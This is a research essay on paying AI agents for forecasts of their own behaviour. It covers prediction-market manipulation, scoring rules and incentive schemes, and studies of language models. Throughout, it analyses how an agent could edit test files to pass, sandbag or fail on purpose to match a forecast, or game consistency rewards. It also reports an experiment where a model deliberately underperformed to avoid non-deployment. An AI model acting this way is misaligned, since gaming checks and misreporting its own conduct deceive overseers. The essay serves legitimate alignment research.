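Traders on Polymarket, an online prediction market, had more money at stake and an easier way to influence the result. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. A trader who holds the contract can buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds. The price moves by less than a tenth of a percent in a typical window, so a trade that shifts it slightly can decide the bet.

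Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of a window rose by about 50%, and the rise was almost four times as large in windows where the bet was still close to even. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds. Prices had not reversed this way before the launch, and a price that moves on real news shouldn't reverse.

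They then singled out the tenth of windows with the largest final burst of trading relative to the rest of the window. When the burst went against a side priced at 90 cents or more ten seconds before the end, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary windows. A large honest trade could also overturn a bet, so this comparison doesn't prove intent by itself. Hedging doesn't explain it well, because a dealer would have little risk from these contracts left to offset once a bet was almost decided.

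In the windows with the largest bursts, 821 of about 243,000 accounts made $8.2 million, mostly at the expense of ordinary traders. Those 821 accounts roughly broke even the rest of the time. These totals are weaker evidence than they look, because Dai and colleagues identified the accounts by their profits in those same windows. Some traders who were merely lucky would also be selected this way and then break even elsewhere.

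Better evidence comes from a rule change in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract using Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds counted for only a sixth as much. In the months before the change, late pushes against a side priced at 90 cents or more succeeded 27% of the time. Afterwards they succeeded 2.5% of the time, about as often as such a side lost in windows without a push. The extra trading in close windows also disappeared, as one would expect if traders had been pushing the price for profit.

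Averaging would probably do less to prevent manipulation in a market on an AI system, because the agent controls its behavior on every task, while the Bitcoin traders controlled only a small part of the trading in each minute. A contract that pays if the agent edits even one test file is easy to manipulate, and a contract on how often it does so over 1,000 tasks is harder for an outsider to manipulate.

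### Are manipulated markets harmless if their prices are accurate?

Prices are calibrated if events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time. One could argue that manipulating outcomes does no harm in a calibrated market, since traders get fair odds and readers get correct forecasts. Much of the research on price manipulation also judges markets by their accuracy.

The argument has some force if the company only wants to plan. To decide how many engineers to keep free next month, it needs a forecast of what the agent will do while the market is running, which a calibrated price provides.

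But calibration compares prices with what happened, not with what would have happened without the market. Whenever Bob trades, the final price is exactly right because he sets it to match the outcome he is about to cause. If bets on test editing raise the chance of an edit from 5% to 30%, a price of 30 cents is perfectly calibrated, but the company faces six times the risk of misconduct. The people who depend on the code are worse off even if every trader got fair odds.

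A market can be well calibrated on average and still offer unfair odds in some cases. On Polymarket, large late pushes against a side priced at 90 cents or more occurred in 304 of about 16,000 windows. In those windows, ordinary traders on the favored side lost far more often than the price implied, but a calibration check that pooled all the windows could easily miss this.

To learn how its agent behaves when nobody is betting, a company needs to compare tasks with and without a market, rather than make the market's price more accurate. It could choose at random which tasks the market covers, then check whether the agent edits test files more often on those tasks than on the rest. Google had too few goals for this experiment, but a company can give a coding agent thousands of tasks.

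## Can payments be designed so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering?

A proper scoring rule that gives a lone forecaster a strict reason to be honest cannot also leave it indifferent to an outcome it controls, because the expected payment for an honest forecast, G(q), always varies with q under such a rule. But the principal can choose where G(q) is highest. If the coding agent's forecasts are honest, the quadratic rule pays it as much for failing every task as for passing them all, while a different rule could pay it well only for passing.

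*Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls a payment scheme principal-aligned if it never gives a forecaster a reason to do something that harms the principal. The paper identifies all the proper scoring rules with this property and shows that guaranteeing it becomes expensive when many people forecast the same event.

### Rewarding accuracy and success together

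When an event can end in success or failure and the principal prefers success, success must pay at least as much as failure for every forecast, because the agent can still change its behavior after forecasting. The quadratic rule breaks this condition for every forecast below 50%. For example, an agent that forecasts a 30% chance of passing a task receives 2 cents if it passes and 82 cents if it fails. The payment for success minus the payment for failure equals the slope of G, the expected payment for an honest forecast, so G must never fall as the forecast probability of success rises.

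One rule that meets the condition pays the following amounts, where p is the reported chance of a pass:

2p − p² for a pass, and −p² for a failure

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, attribute this rule to Othman and Sandholm and describe it as a variant of the quadratic rule. If the true chance of a pass is q, the agent expects q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

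q² − (p − q)²

The agent does best to report p = q, and it then earns q² on average.

| True and reported chance of a pass | Payment for a pass | Payment for a failure | Expected payment | Expected payment under the quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| 70% | $0.91 | −$0.49 | $0.49 | $0.58 |
| 100% | $1.00 | −$1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Over 100 tasks, an agent that forecasts a 70% pass rate, then tries and passes 70%, earns $49. An agent that forecasts failure and then fails on purpose earns nothing, and one that forecasts 70% and then fails every task owes the company $49.

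Damani and colleagues used this rule in training. They gave one point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence p, which comes to 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. The rule equals half the quadratic payment, plus a $1 bonus for each pass, minus a constant 50 cents. That bonus is exactly the minimum needed to keep even the weakest agent trying.

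For a forecast of misconduct, the company can count a task as a success if the agent leaves the test files alone. The quadratic rule could push an agent that already cheats on most tasks to cheat on all of them, but this rule pays nothing to an agent that always cheats and says so. It is no better than the quadratic rule at getting an agent to admit rare misconduct. An agent that edits the tests in 5 of 1,000 tasks gains a total of 2.5 cents by admitting it and about $10 by stopping. Under the quadratic rule, it would gain 5 cents by admitting it.

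The drawback is that the agent now gains from success however it achieves it. If it can pass 70% of the tasks honestly and the rest by weakening the tests, cheating raises its payment from $49 to $100. So the company must choose an event that it would still want if the agent pursued it by every available means. Passing hidden tests that the agent can't edit would be better than passing the visible ones. Approval by an engineer who reads the code might be better still, although an agent could learn to write code that only looks right.

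The rule can also distort how the agent divides its effort. Suppose it has two tasks and limited computing time. If it splits the time between them, it has a 60% chance of passing each. If it spends all the time on one, it will certainly pass that task and fail the other. Splitting produces 1.2 passes and earns 72 cents on average, while concentrating produces one pass and earns $1. The company can avoid this by asking for a single forecast of the pass rate across both tasks. Splitting still earns 72 cents on average, while concentrating now earns 50 cents. But the company no longer learns which task is more likely to fail.

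### The cost of many forecasters

In the kind of automated market Alice and Bob used, most payments cancel because the score one trader receives is the score the next trader pays. Whoever runs the market pays only the difference between the last score and the first. With the rule above and an opening price of 50 cents, this is never more than 25 cents, however many people trade.

This sharing undoes the alignment. A trader who honestly lowers the price from 70 cents to 30 cents gains 40 cents if the task fails and loses 40 cents if it passes, and so has a reason to make it fail. Chen and Pennock (2010) explain in *Designing Markets for Prediction* that, to remedy this, the principal has to pay every trader a bonus for the desired outcome large enough to outweigh anything that trader could gain by manipulating the event.

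The company could do this by paying each trader for their full score instead of for their improvement on the previous score. Nobody would gain from a failure, but if ten traders were all rightly certain of a pass, the company would pay $10 instead of at most 25 cents. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any principal-aligned scheme for n forecasters costs on the order of n times as much as one that ignores manipulation. They find a similar result when the principal's preferences are uncertain or when the forecasters can take only certain actions.

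A company that wants ten opinions about its agent could save most of this money by asking forecasters who can't influence the agent, because they don't need a stake in its success.

### Forecasting how long the work will take

An agent can also steer a forecast by working slowly. If the company pays only for accuracy, an agent that forecast six hours and finishes in four should wait two hours before handing in the work. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, looked for rules that reward an accurate forecast without rewarding delay. For work that takes at most ten hours, one rule in the family they found is

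score = (10 − hours taken)² − (hours taken − hours forecast)²

The first term rewards speed and the second penalizes inaccuracy. An agent that forecasts six hours scores 32 if it finishes in four, but 16 if it waits until the sixth hour. If it had forecast four hours and finished in four, it would have scored 36. An agent that is unsure how long the work will take does best to report its average estimate, because the forecast affects only the second term.

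In the model, a worker shares what they know with a manager, who makes the forecast. Suppose the manager's score depends only on accuracy, while the worker's score falls with the time taken and rises with the forecast time. The worker would then withhold any information that would lead to a tighter deadline. The two might also agree on a generous deadline, with the worker finishing exactly on time. Bacon and colleagues prove that if both receive the kind of score described above, neither has a reason to withhold information or agree on a generous deadline.

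They assume that a worker can pretend a finished task is unfinished, but can't pretend an unfinished task is finished. A coding agent can do the latter by handing in a repair that doesn't work. Under this rule, the agent would gain by declaring the task complete immediately, unless the company could check the work.

### The Soviet bonus scheme

Soviet planners had a similar problem with factories. A manager whose bonus depended on beating a quota had a reason to understate what the factory could produce, but planners needed to know roughly how much each factory would deliver in order to coordinate supplies. Under a reform that began in 1971, managers chose their own targets, and the bonus depended on both the target and the result. Weitzman analyzed the scheme in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976).

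The planners first announce a starting target, a starting bonus and three rates, α, β and γ. The manager then chooses a target, which fixes the planned bonus:

planned bonus = starting bonus + β × (chosen target − starting target)

After production, the planners adjust the bonus for the result:

final bonus = planned bonus + α × (result − chosen target), if the factory meets or beats the target

final bonus = planned bonus − γ × (chosen target − result), if it falls short

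The rates must satisfy 0 < α < β < γ, so that a unit the manager promised and delivered earns more than an unpromised one, and a unit the manager promised but didn't deliver costs more than the promise earned. Soviet guidelines set α at least 30% below β, and γ at least 30% above it.

The company could pay its coding agent this way for a batch of 100 tasks. The starting target is 60 passes with a bonus of $60, and the bonus rises or falls by $1 for each pass the agent adds to or removes from the target. The agent then earns 70 cents for each pass above its target and loses $1.30 for each pass below it. If it knows it will pass 70 tasks, it earns the most, $70, by choosing a target of 70. A target of 60 would earn it $60 plus $7 for the ten extra passes, or $67, and a target of 80 would earn it $80 minus $13 for the ten missing passes, also $67. Whatever the target, each further pass adds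 either 70 cents or $1.30 to the agent's pay, so it never gains by failing on purpose.

An agent that is unsure of the result has to weigh the two kinds of error. Raising the target by one pass adds β to the planned bonus. If the agent meets the higher target anyway, it loses α, because one fewer pass counts as extra. If it falls short, it loses γ. Let P be the probability of meeting the target. The agent should keep raising the target until the expected gain equals the expected loss:

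P × (β − α) = (1 − P) × (γ − β)

Solving for P gives

P = (γ − β) / (γ − α)

The agent therefore reports a quantile, a level that the result has a given chance of reaching. With the rates above, P is 0.30/0.60, or one half, so the agent reports its median estimate. If the company raises the penalty for a shortfall to $1.90, P becomes 0.90/1.20, and the agent chooses a target that it has a 75% chance of meeting. This suits a company for which a shortage of engineers is much worse than a surplus. Weitzman recommends setting the rates in proportion to the principal's gain from a promised unit, its gain from an unexpected unit, and its loss from a shortfall. An agent that dislikes risk will choose a lower target than the formula implies.

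The formula treats the result as partly luck, but Weitzman also considers a factory that can raise its output with extra effort. If making up a missing unit costs less than the penalty γ, the factory will make it up, and that cost replaces γ in the formula. For a coding agent whose extra effort costs $1.10 a pass, P falls to 0.10/0.40, so the agent chooses a target that it has only a 25% chance of meeting with ordinary effort, and then works until it meets it. Because the target is then partly a commitment, the company can rely on it more than on a plain forecast.

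The agent could also close the gap by editing the tests. If an edit costs it less than the $1 it earns for promising another pass, it earns the most by promising 100 passes and editing every test it would otherwise fail.

### How sandbagging returns

The scheme gives a manager no reason to hold back as long as this year's result doesn't affect next year's terms. But planners usually raise a target after a good year, which economists call the ratchet principle. A manager who expects this has a reason to avoid producing conspicuously more than the plan.

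Suppose the company raises the agent's starting target by half a pass for every extra pass it achieves this month, keeps the new target for three months, and leaves the starting bonus unchanged. An extra pass that the agent promised earns it $1 now, but the higher target costs it 50 cents in each of the next three months, or $1.50 in total. The agent therefore does better to sandbag, promising and delivering less, even though each month's terms taken alone still reward honesty and effort.

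Weitzman left this problem out of the formal model and did not think the reform had eliminated it. The reform made it less severe, because planners were supposed to set each year's numbers at the start of a five-year plan and not change them. But the instructions allowed changes in extraordinary circumstances, and it was unclear how planners would act if conditions changed. Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see how it worked in practice.

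A company would also find it hard to keep an agent's terms fixed, since the agent's record is the obvious guide to what it can do. The ratchet does not depend on Weitzman's formula. If the company responds to good results with harder tasks or a lower rate of pay, it creates the same incentive to hold back under the 2p − p² rule. The agent will hold back only if it cares about later payments, so a model trained only on its reward for the current batch has less reason to do so than one whose training covers many months of work.

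### Paying for advice

A forecaster can steer by influencing which option the company chooses. Suppose the company can either rewrite a faulty module, which has a 50% chance of success, or patch it, which has a 25% chance. It asks a model to forecast each option, chooses the one with the higher forecast chance of success, and pays the model for that forecast's accuracy. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns an average of 50 cents for the rewrite and 62.5 cents for the patch, because the patch's result is easier to predict. The model therefore gains by claiming that the rewrite has only a 20% chance, below the patch's 25%, so that the company chooses the patch.

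In 2010, Othman and Sandholm proved that no rule for paying a single adviser solves this problem if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the company always takes the option that looks best. The 2p − p² rule avoids the problem by favoring success. It pays an average of 25 cents for the rewrite and about 6 cents for the patch, so the adviser wants the company to choose the rewrite.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that every payment scheme that works for a single adviser amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's project. Each share pays $1 for each unit of value the principal obtains. If the price rises with each share, the adviser buys until the next share would cost more than they expect it to pay, so the number they buy reveals how valuable they expect the project to be. Under the 2p − p² rule, for example, a forecast of 70% amounts to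 buying 1.4 shares for a total of 49 cents, and each share pays $1 if the project succeeds.

The company learns only a plan's expected value, not the probability of each outcome. Suppose a task is worth $1 to the company if the agent passes the tests honestly, 50 cents if it fails honestly, and nothing if it edits the tests. One plan always leads to an honest failure, while another leads to an honest pass half the time and to edited tests the other half. Both plans are worth 50 cents on average, so the scheme has to pay the same for either forecast. If it paid more for one, it could tempt the adviser to recommend that plan over a slightly better one. The company therefore can't use such a scheme to pay for an accurate estimate of how often the agent will edit the tests.

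When the company has several advisers, none of them must be able to profit from the project's failure, so the company can't let them bet against it. It also can't pay them according to how much they change its mind, as a prediction market does. Even an adviser who turns out to know nothing useful can expect some payment. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying each adviser according to what the company would have paid in advance for what that adviser might know.

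Another solution is to choose partly at random, so that the adviser gains nothing by steering the choice. The company might take the option with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time, and divide the payment by the probability of choosing the option it took. It then pays for the less likely option only 1% of the time, but pays 100 times as much when it does. The two effects cancel, so the adviser expects the same total whichever option it makes look better. Chen and Kash prove that some payment rule makes honest forecasts strictly best for every option, provided each option always has a chance of being chosen.

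The company then has to carry out the worse option when the draw selects it, and risk paying up to $100 for a forecast that would otherwise earn at most $1. Random choice also doesn't guarantee accurate market prices. In one example from Chen and Kash, a market already shows the correct probabilities for two options, 80% and 70%, but the next trader profits by moving both to 75%, so the company can no longer see from the prices which option is better.

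### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses two forecasters so that the company remains free to choose the better option. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's, so one forecaster's gain is the other's loss. An option that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the company toward it.

In the example of the faulty module, suppose one forecaster gives the rewrite a 20% chance of success and the other honestly says 50%. The company judges each option by the more favorable of the two forecasts, so it chooses the rewrite. Under the quadratic rule, the dishonest forecaster loses 18 cents to the honest one on average. Overstating an option's chance doesn't work either, because the rival can forecast that option honestly and win when the company takes it. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium,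 the company takes its best option and receives honest forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that use this kind of competition have that effect.

Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. Models trained without competition learned to influence the decision. Their forecasts improved for the actions the simulated principal took but got worse overall, and the principal's gains leveled off. With competition, forecasts improved across all the actions and the principal kept gaining. Competition also removed manipulation that models had already learned, and it worked faster when the two competing forecasts differed slightly.

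The proof assumes that both forecasters know the same things. In the discussion under *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a reader asked whether rivals might try to make the world harder to predict, and was told that the scoring rules prevent this as well. That is right if the extra confusion hurts both forecasters equally, but a forecaster that could confuse only its rival would gain from doing so.

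### When the adviser also does the work

Selling shares to the forecaster still helps when the forecaster carries out the work itself. An agent that owns shares in the project has an incentive to make it succeed, whether by recommending a good plan or by working hard. As before, the shares can pay only for success that the company can measure.

Random choice helps much less, because the company can't randomize whether the agent tries. Random choice can even increase the agent's gain from steering. Under the quadratic rule, an agent with a 70% chance of passing gains 42 cents by forecasting failure and then failing on purpose. If the company multiplies the payment by 100 because it has taken an unlikely option, the agent gains $42.

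The company can still randomize its own decisions, such as how closely to supervise the agent. It could ask how often the agent would edit the tests under light and under close supervision, assign one of the two levels at random, and scale the payment accordingly. The agent would then have no reason to exaggerate its misconduct to bring on supervision that makes its behavior easier to predict. To discourage the misconduct itself, the company would also need the 2p − p² rule at each level of supervision.

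Competition between forecasters can backfire if one of them is also the agent doing the work. The agent could secretly decide to edit the tests in every task or in none, and forecast accordingly. It would score $1 a task, while a rival that couldn't guess the decision could do no better than forecast 50% and score 50 cents. The agent would win 50 cents a task by being unpredictable to everyone else. Hudson's result applies more naturally when neither forecaster is the agent.

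An agent may also have its own interest in the outcome. Boutilier (2012) designs payments that cancel an expert's interest in the principal's decision, so that the expert has the same incentives as under an ordinary scoring rule. The method assumes that the principal fully knows that interest. If a company knew exactly how much its agent would gain from editing the tests, it would have less need to ask for a forecast.

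| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2p − p² for success, −p² for failure | The reason to fail on purpose | A reason to fake success, and little reward for admitting rare misconduct |
| A full aligned score for each of n forecasters (Shi and colleagues) | Each forecaster's reason to sabotage the event | A cost that grows with n |
| A score for speed and accuracy (Bacon and colleagues) | The reason to delay work to match a forecast | A reason to hand in unfinished work |
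| A self-chosen target with three rates (Weitzman) | The reason to set a low target or hold back within one period | Sandbagging if good results lead to harder terms, and a reason to fake success |
| Shares in the project (Oesterheld and Conitzer) | The reason to prefer a predictable plan to a better one | No payment for the probabilities of particular outcomes, and a reason to inflate measured success |
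| Partly random decisions (Chen and Kash) | The reason to influence the principal's choice | Occasional bad choices, very large payments, and an acting forecaster's control of the result |
| Two competing forecasters (Hudson) | The reason to influence the principal's choice, if both know the same things | An acting forecaster's reason to surprise its rival |

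## What do language models do when their self-forecasts have consequences?

Payments can improve an agent's forecasts, or tempt it to change the behavior it forecast, only if the agent responds to payments. Researchers have used two methods to test whether language models do. Some tell a model in the prompt that it will gain or lose money, and record what it chooses. Others train a model with a reward that depends on whether its statements about itself match its behavior. Models respond to both, but few of the experiments let a model gain by changing the behavior it had forecast.

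### Contracts that a model can accept or decline

The clearest test with stated stakes is the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, in which a model earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and stated its chance of success on each before accepting or declining. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was shown the result and its total profit so far. The researchers ran 512 such sequences, mixing tasks that every model had solved in earlier tests with tasks that every model had failed.

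At even odds, a bettor who cares only about average profit should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. Every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract, although the models had failed about half the tasks they attempted.

Experience changed the models' choices more than their forecasts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers, as a perfect forecaster would, and its profits rose. It was no better at distinguishing tasks it could solve from tasks it couldn't, but it earned more because it turned down the contracts it was least sure of. GPT-4.1 saw the same kind of results but hardly changed its choices, and it roughly broke even. The prompt probably helped the models that improved, because it included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

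Barkan and colleagues then checked whether each model's choices fitted its own forecasts. For each model, and for each level of profit so far, they looked for the stated chance of success above which the model accepted contracts. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They also show how a model weighs losses against gains, because a bettor at its cutoff is indifferent between accepting and declining:

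cutoff × value of gaining $1 = (1 − cutoff) × cost of losing $1

All the models were averse to risk. A model with a cutoff of 70%, for example, treats a lost dollar as 2.3 times as important as a gained one. If a company pays for forecasts under the quadratic rule, a risk-averse forecaster does better to shift its report toward 50%, where the payment is the same whatever happens.

The contracts gave the models no reason to change their behavior to match their forecasts. A model that declined a contract lost nothing, and one that accepted and then failed on purpose lost a dollar. The payment depended on whether the model accepted and whether it succeeded, not on the probability it stated.

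Another experiment in the same study came closer to testing steering, though Barkan and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on software repairs and estimated their chance of success after each step. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that they were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not success at the task. A model aiming only for accurate estimates could have forecast 0% from the start and submitted a broken repair. Instead, every model overestimated its success rate, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. The models evidently didn't routinely fail on purpose to look accurate. This is weak evidence against steering, though, because the researchers also asked the models to try their best, and the models gained nothing from an accurate estimate.

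### Stakes that move the forecast

The models that Barkan and colleagues tested gave a probability and a decision in the same answer, so a model could have adjusted the probability to justify the decision. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models evidence about an event, such as a student dropping out of college, and asked only for its probability. In a fresh conversation, they gave the same evidence, added how bad each kind of mistake would be, and asked for both a probability and a decision.

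Suppose that giving a student unnecessary support costs 100, and that failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The best policy is to offer support whenever the chance of dropping out is above 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9%. The costs should affect this threshold but not the estimated chance of dropping out, since cheap support doesn't make a student more likely to drop out.

The payoffs nevertheless shifted the models' stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points when the models answered without written reasoning, after allowing for random variation between answers. Between a quarter and a half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Yamin and colleagues then trained each model to keep its original probability and make the decision it implied, which cut the shift to between 2 and 12 points. Decisions improved too,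 but when the payoffs were described in a wholly unfamiliar way, 16% to 43% of the trained models' decisions still contradicted their stated probabilities.

These models had at most 12 billion parameters, and the earlier evaluations that Yamin and colleagues cite found larger models fairly coherent. The models also couldn't affect the events, so the shifts were clearly errors. A similar shift in a self-forecast would be ambiguous. If a coding agent lowered its forecast that it would edit tests from 30% to 5% after the company announced a payment, it might have changed its plans or only its answer. The company would have to measure how often the agent edited tests to find out.

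*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), a small pilot, also tested forecasts of events outside the forecaster's control. Three models predicted whether six other models would answer math and logic questions correctly. The forecasters were right 81.5% of the time when they could bet a fictional currency and 79.1% of the time without bets, a difference that could be due to chance. Bet size was more informative, with the largest bets winning 168 times out of 170 and the smallest winning 74% of the time. But forecasters without bets gave only yes-or-no predictions, so the pilot doesn't show that bets reveal more than a stated probability would.

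### Training a model to match its own description

Reward in training is a more consequential stake than imaginary dollars, because it changes what the model does later. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, rewarded models for consistency between how they described their behavior and how they behaved. In separate conversations, a model gives an explanation, meaning a general statement of how it behaves, and then responds to a particular request. A function φ scores how well the explanation predicts the response. Training minimizes the loss

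L = −E[φ(explanation, behavior)]

where E is the average over the model's explanations and responses. Minimizing this loss is the same as maximizing the average consistency score. The score can rise because the explanation comes to fit the behavior or because the behavior comes to fit the explanation. Pres and colleagues control the balance with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

L = λ × L(behavior) + (1 − λ) × L(explanation)

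When λ = 0, the training reinforces only better explanations, and when λ = 1, only behavior that fits the explanations the model already gives.

Their first experiment is close to a staked self-forecast. They taught a model to produce strings of flips for 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of heads. The model also saw that chance stated for 50 of the coins, but saw only flips for the other 50. The researchers then rewarded it for stating the chance of heads on 40 of the flips-only coins, using the logarithmic rule to score each statement against the model's own flips.

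On the last ten coins, which were kept out of this training as a test, the match between the model's stated chance and its own flips rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64. An R² of 1 means perfect forecasts, and 0 means forecasts no better than giving the average for every coin. A model shown the true chances for the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so training with the reward worked about as well as training with the correct answers.

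The model produced the flips itself, so it could have scored better by producing only heads and saying so. Under this rule, an accurate description of a fair coin scores −0.69 per flip, while an accurate description of all heads scores 0, the maximum. Pres and colleagues prevented this by rewarding only the explanations and penalizing any drift in the flips.

### Two ways to raise the same score

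In the second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stated a rule for handling each of several kinds of sensitive request, such as those that might elicit hate speech. Eight copies of the same model then acted as judges and scored whether its responses followed the rule. Each judge was instructed to favor or reject a particular ethical theory.

To test the rules, the researchers had another model, the auditor, write new requests that each rule implied the Llama model would refuse. They also counted how often the Llama model complied with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

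| What the training changed | Predicted refusals that occurred | HarmBench failures | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 15.0% | 1–3% |
| Explanations | 92% | somewhat below 15% | 3% |
| Both | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behavior | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

Training the model's explanations made it much easier to predict but only a little safer. Training its behavior almost eliminated HarmBench failures, though the model also refused more harmless requests. When the researchers trained behavior using a judge that wasn't given any rules, the auditor's predictions were slightly more accurate than after training with the rules, so part of the improvement may have had little to do with the rules themselves.

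In one example, a user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements and flag minority candidates who might not fit a university's traditional values. The untrained model's rule forbids discriminatory content, but the model offers to help, and none of the eight judges find its rule and response consistent. The model refuses after behavior training, but after explanation training it still helps, and its rule now forbids only things like bomb recipes and instructions for suicide. All eight judges approve both trained versions. They were told to reject any rule irrelevant to the request, so they were probably too lenient.

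A company that rewarded its coding agent for consistency could see the same two results. The agent might stop editing tests, or it might replace "I never edit tests" with a narrower claim that fits its edits. Pres and colleagues controlled the training, so they could use λ to choose between these outcomes. A company that rewards an already trained agent for accuracy has no equivalent way to choose.

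A model can also raise its score with consistent but useless statements. For example, a model that claims to refuse everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. Without safeguards, the models often ended up saying that they follow the principle "be safe", whatever the topic. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific criteria and added a reward for engaging with requests. These measures worked less well on a Qwen model that complied with almost everything, because a vague rule fitted its behavior as well as a precise one.

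Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, found that models could also make the questions easier. A model invented tasks it considered feasible or infeasible, judged each one eight times, and was rewarded for the share of judgments that agreed with the majority. The models began to propose tasks so simple or so complex that their judgments would agree. The researchers had to filter these out, along with keywords such as "generating images", which a text-only model reliably judges infeasible. With the filters, both models improved on a separate test of telling answerable from unanswerable questions, one from 56 to 63 and the other from 62 to 68. A coding agent that could choose which tasks to forecast could similarly look accurate by picking those with predictable outcomes.

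### Training that moves the target

Pres and colleagues needed a penalty to keep the behavior from changing because the same network produces both the forecasts and the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models without such a penalty on records of the models' own past behavior, using examples rather than a reward for accuracy. The models learned to predict a bias toward answering yes. The researchers measured this bias by comparing how often a model endorses a behavior when endorsing it means answering yes and when it means answering no.

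All four models became better at predicting their own bias. The correlation between a Gemma model's forecasts and its measured bias rose from 0.76 before training to 0.95 afterward. But the training also changed the models' bias, by an average of 4 to 27 percentage points depending on the model. After training, a Qwen model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behavior but only 0.85 with its new behavior, so they partly described the model as it was before training. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of a Llama model, whose behavior changed the most, but their own figures show that its forecasts fitted its new behavior (0.93) better than its old behavior (0.74).

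Some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge came from models becoming easier for anyone to predict. On a test of discrimination, the correlation between the Llama model's self-forecasts and its behavior rose by 0.22. But predictions based only on other models' behavior also improved, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more like the other models, even though nobody had rewarded it for being predictable. A company that checked only whether its agent's forecasts had improved could mistake this change in behavior for self-knowledge.

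Blandfort and Pawar also trained Llama to predict features of its next reply, as Binder and colleagues had done, but this training didn't generalize far either. Llama's accuracy on such questions rose from 46% to 74%, but its forecasts of how often it behaves in certain ways barely improved, with the correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19. A company therefore can't train an agent on questions about single replies and expect good forecasts of its conduct across many tasks.

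### Do models underperform when success would cost them something?

An agent paid only for the accuracy of its self-forecasts can profit by predicting that it will fail and then failing on purpose. Experiments have shown that at least some models will underperform to avoid a consequence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one such experiment. Researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematical research, and that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without the threat, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

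This model inferred on its own that a good result would have bad consequences, and a payment for accuracy could trigger the same kind of reasoning. But the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat. The result shows that the model could sandbag when given a reason, but it is weak evidence of how often models do so in ordinary work.

In other studies, researchers simply tell a model to do badly. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that leading models can underperform on dangerous topics while keeping their general performance, but that small models are clumsier. A model that knew the right answers and avoided them should score below chance, but in a pilot with small models, none of 12 test combinations produced scores significantly below chance. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed the instruction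 mostly by favoring certain answer positions. It chose option E or F 58% of the time, which an evaluator could easily notice.

Underperforming to hit a specific score also takes self-knowledge. Suppose an agent can pass 60 of 100 tasks but believes it can pass 80, and wants to score 50. It deliberately fails 30 of the 80 tasks it thinks it can pass. If it picks them at random, it gives up about 22 of the 60 it could have passed and scores about 38. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their targets this way by a detectable margin. An agent that forecasts total failure doesn't have this problem, since it can fail every task without knowing which ones it could have passed.

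There is less evidence on whether models learn to fail when training rewards accurate confidence. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Damani and colleagues tried some reward functions that let a model earn more by failing deliberately, but showed no concrete evidence that models exploited them on practical datasets. A model trained with such a reward function therefore won't necessarily learn to exploit it.

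Some developers close such loopholes in advance. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents that use tools, identifies a "safe failure" loophole in the reward that Damani and colleagues chose. An answer given with zero confidence earns nothing, whether it is correct or wrong. One remedy it tested was to cut the penalty for inaccurate confidence to a third, so that even a correct answer with zero confidence earns two thirds of a point. Another was a reward under which every correct answer earns more than any wrong one.

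### The missing experiment

None of these studies tested a capable agent that had a real stake in the accuracy of forecasts about its own behavior and was free to steer that behavior. Barkan and colleagues' repair agents had this freedom but no real stake. Training gave Pres and colleagues' models a stake, but the models were small, and the researchers chose whether the explanations or the behavior would change.

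A company could run such an experiment with its coding agent. It would ask the agent to forecast how many tasks it will pass and how often it will edit the tests. It would then randomly assign each batch of tasks no payment for accuracy, payment under the quadratic rule, or payment under the 2p − p² rule, which also rewards success. If the agent responds to its incentives, it should fail more tasks under the quadratic rule and edit more tests under the rule that rewards passing. The payment would have to matter to the agent, and using it as the reward in training is the most dependable way to ensure that. Each of Pres and colleagues' runs on sensitive requests took about a day on a single processor, but training a leading agent on long tasks would take far more computation.

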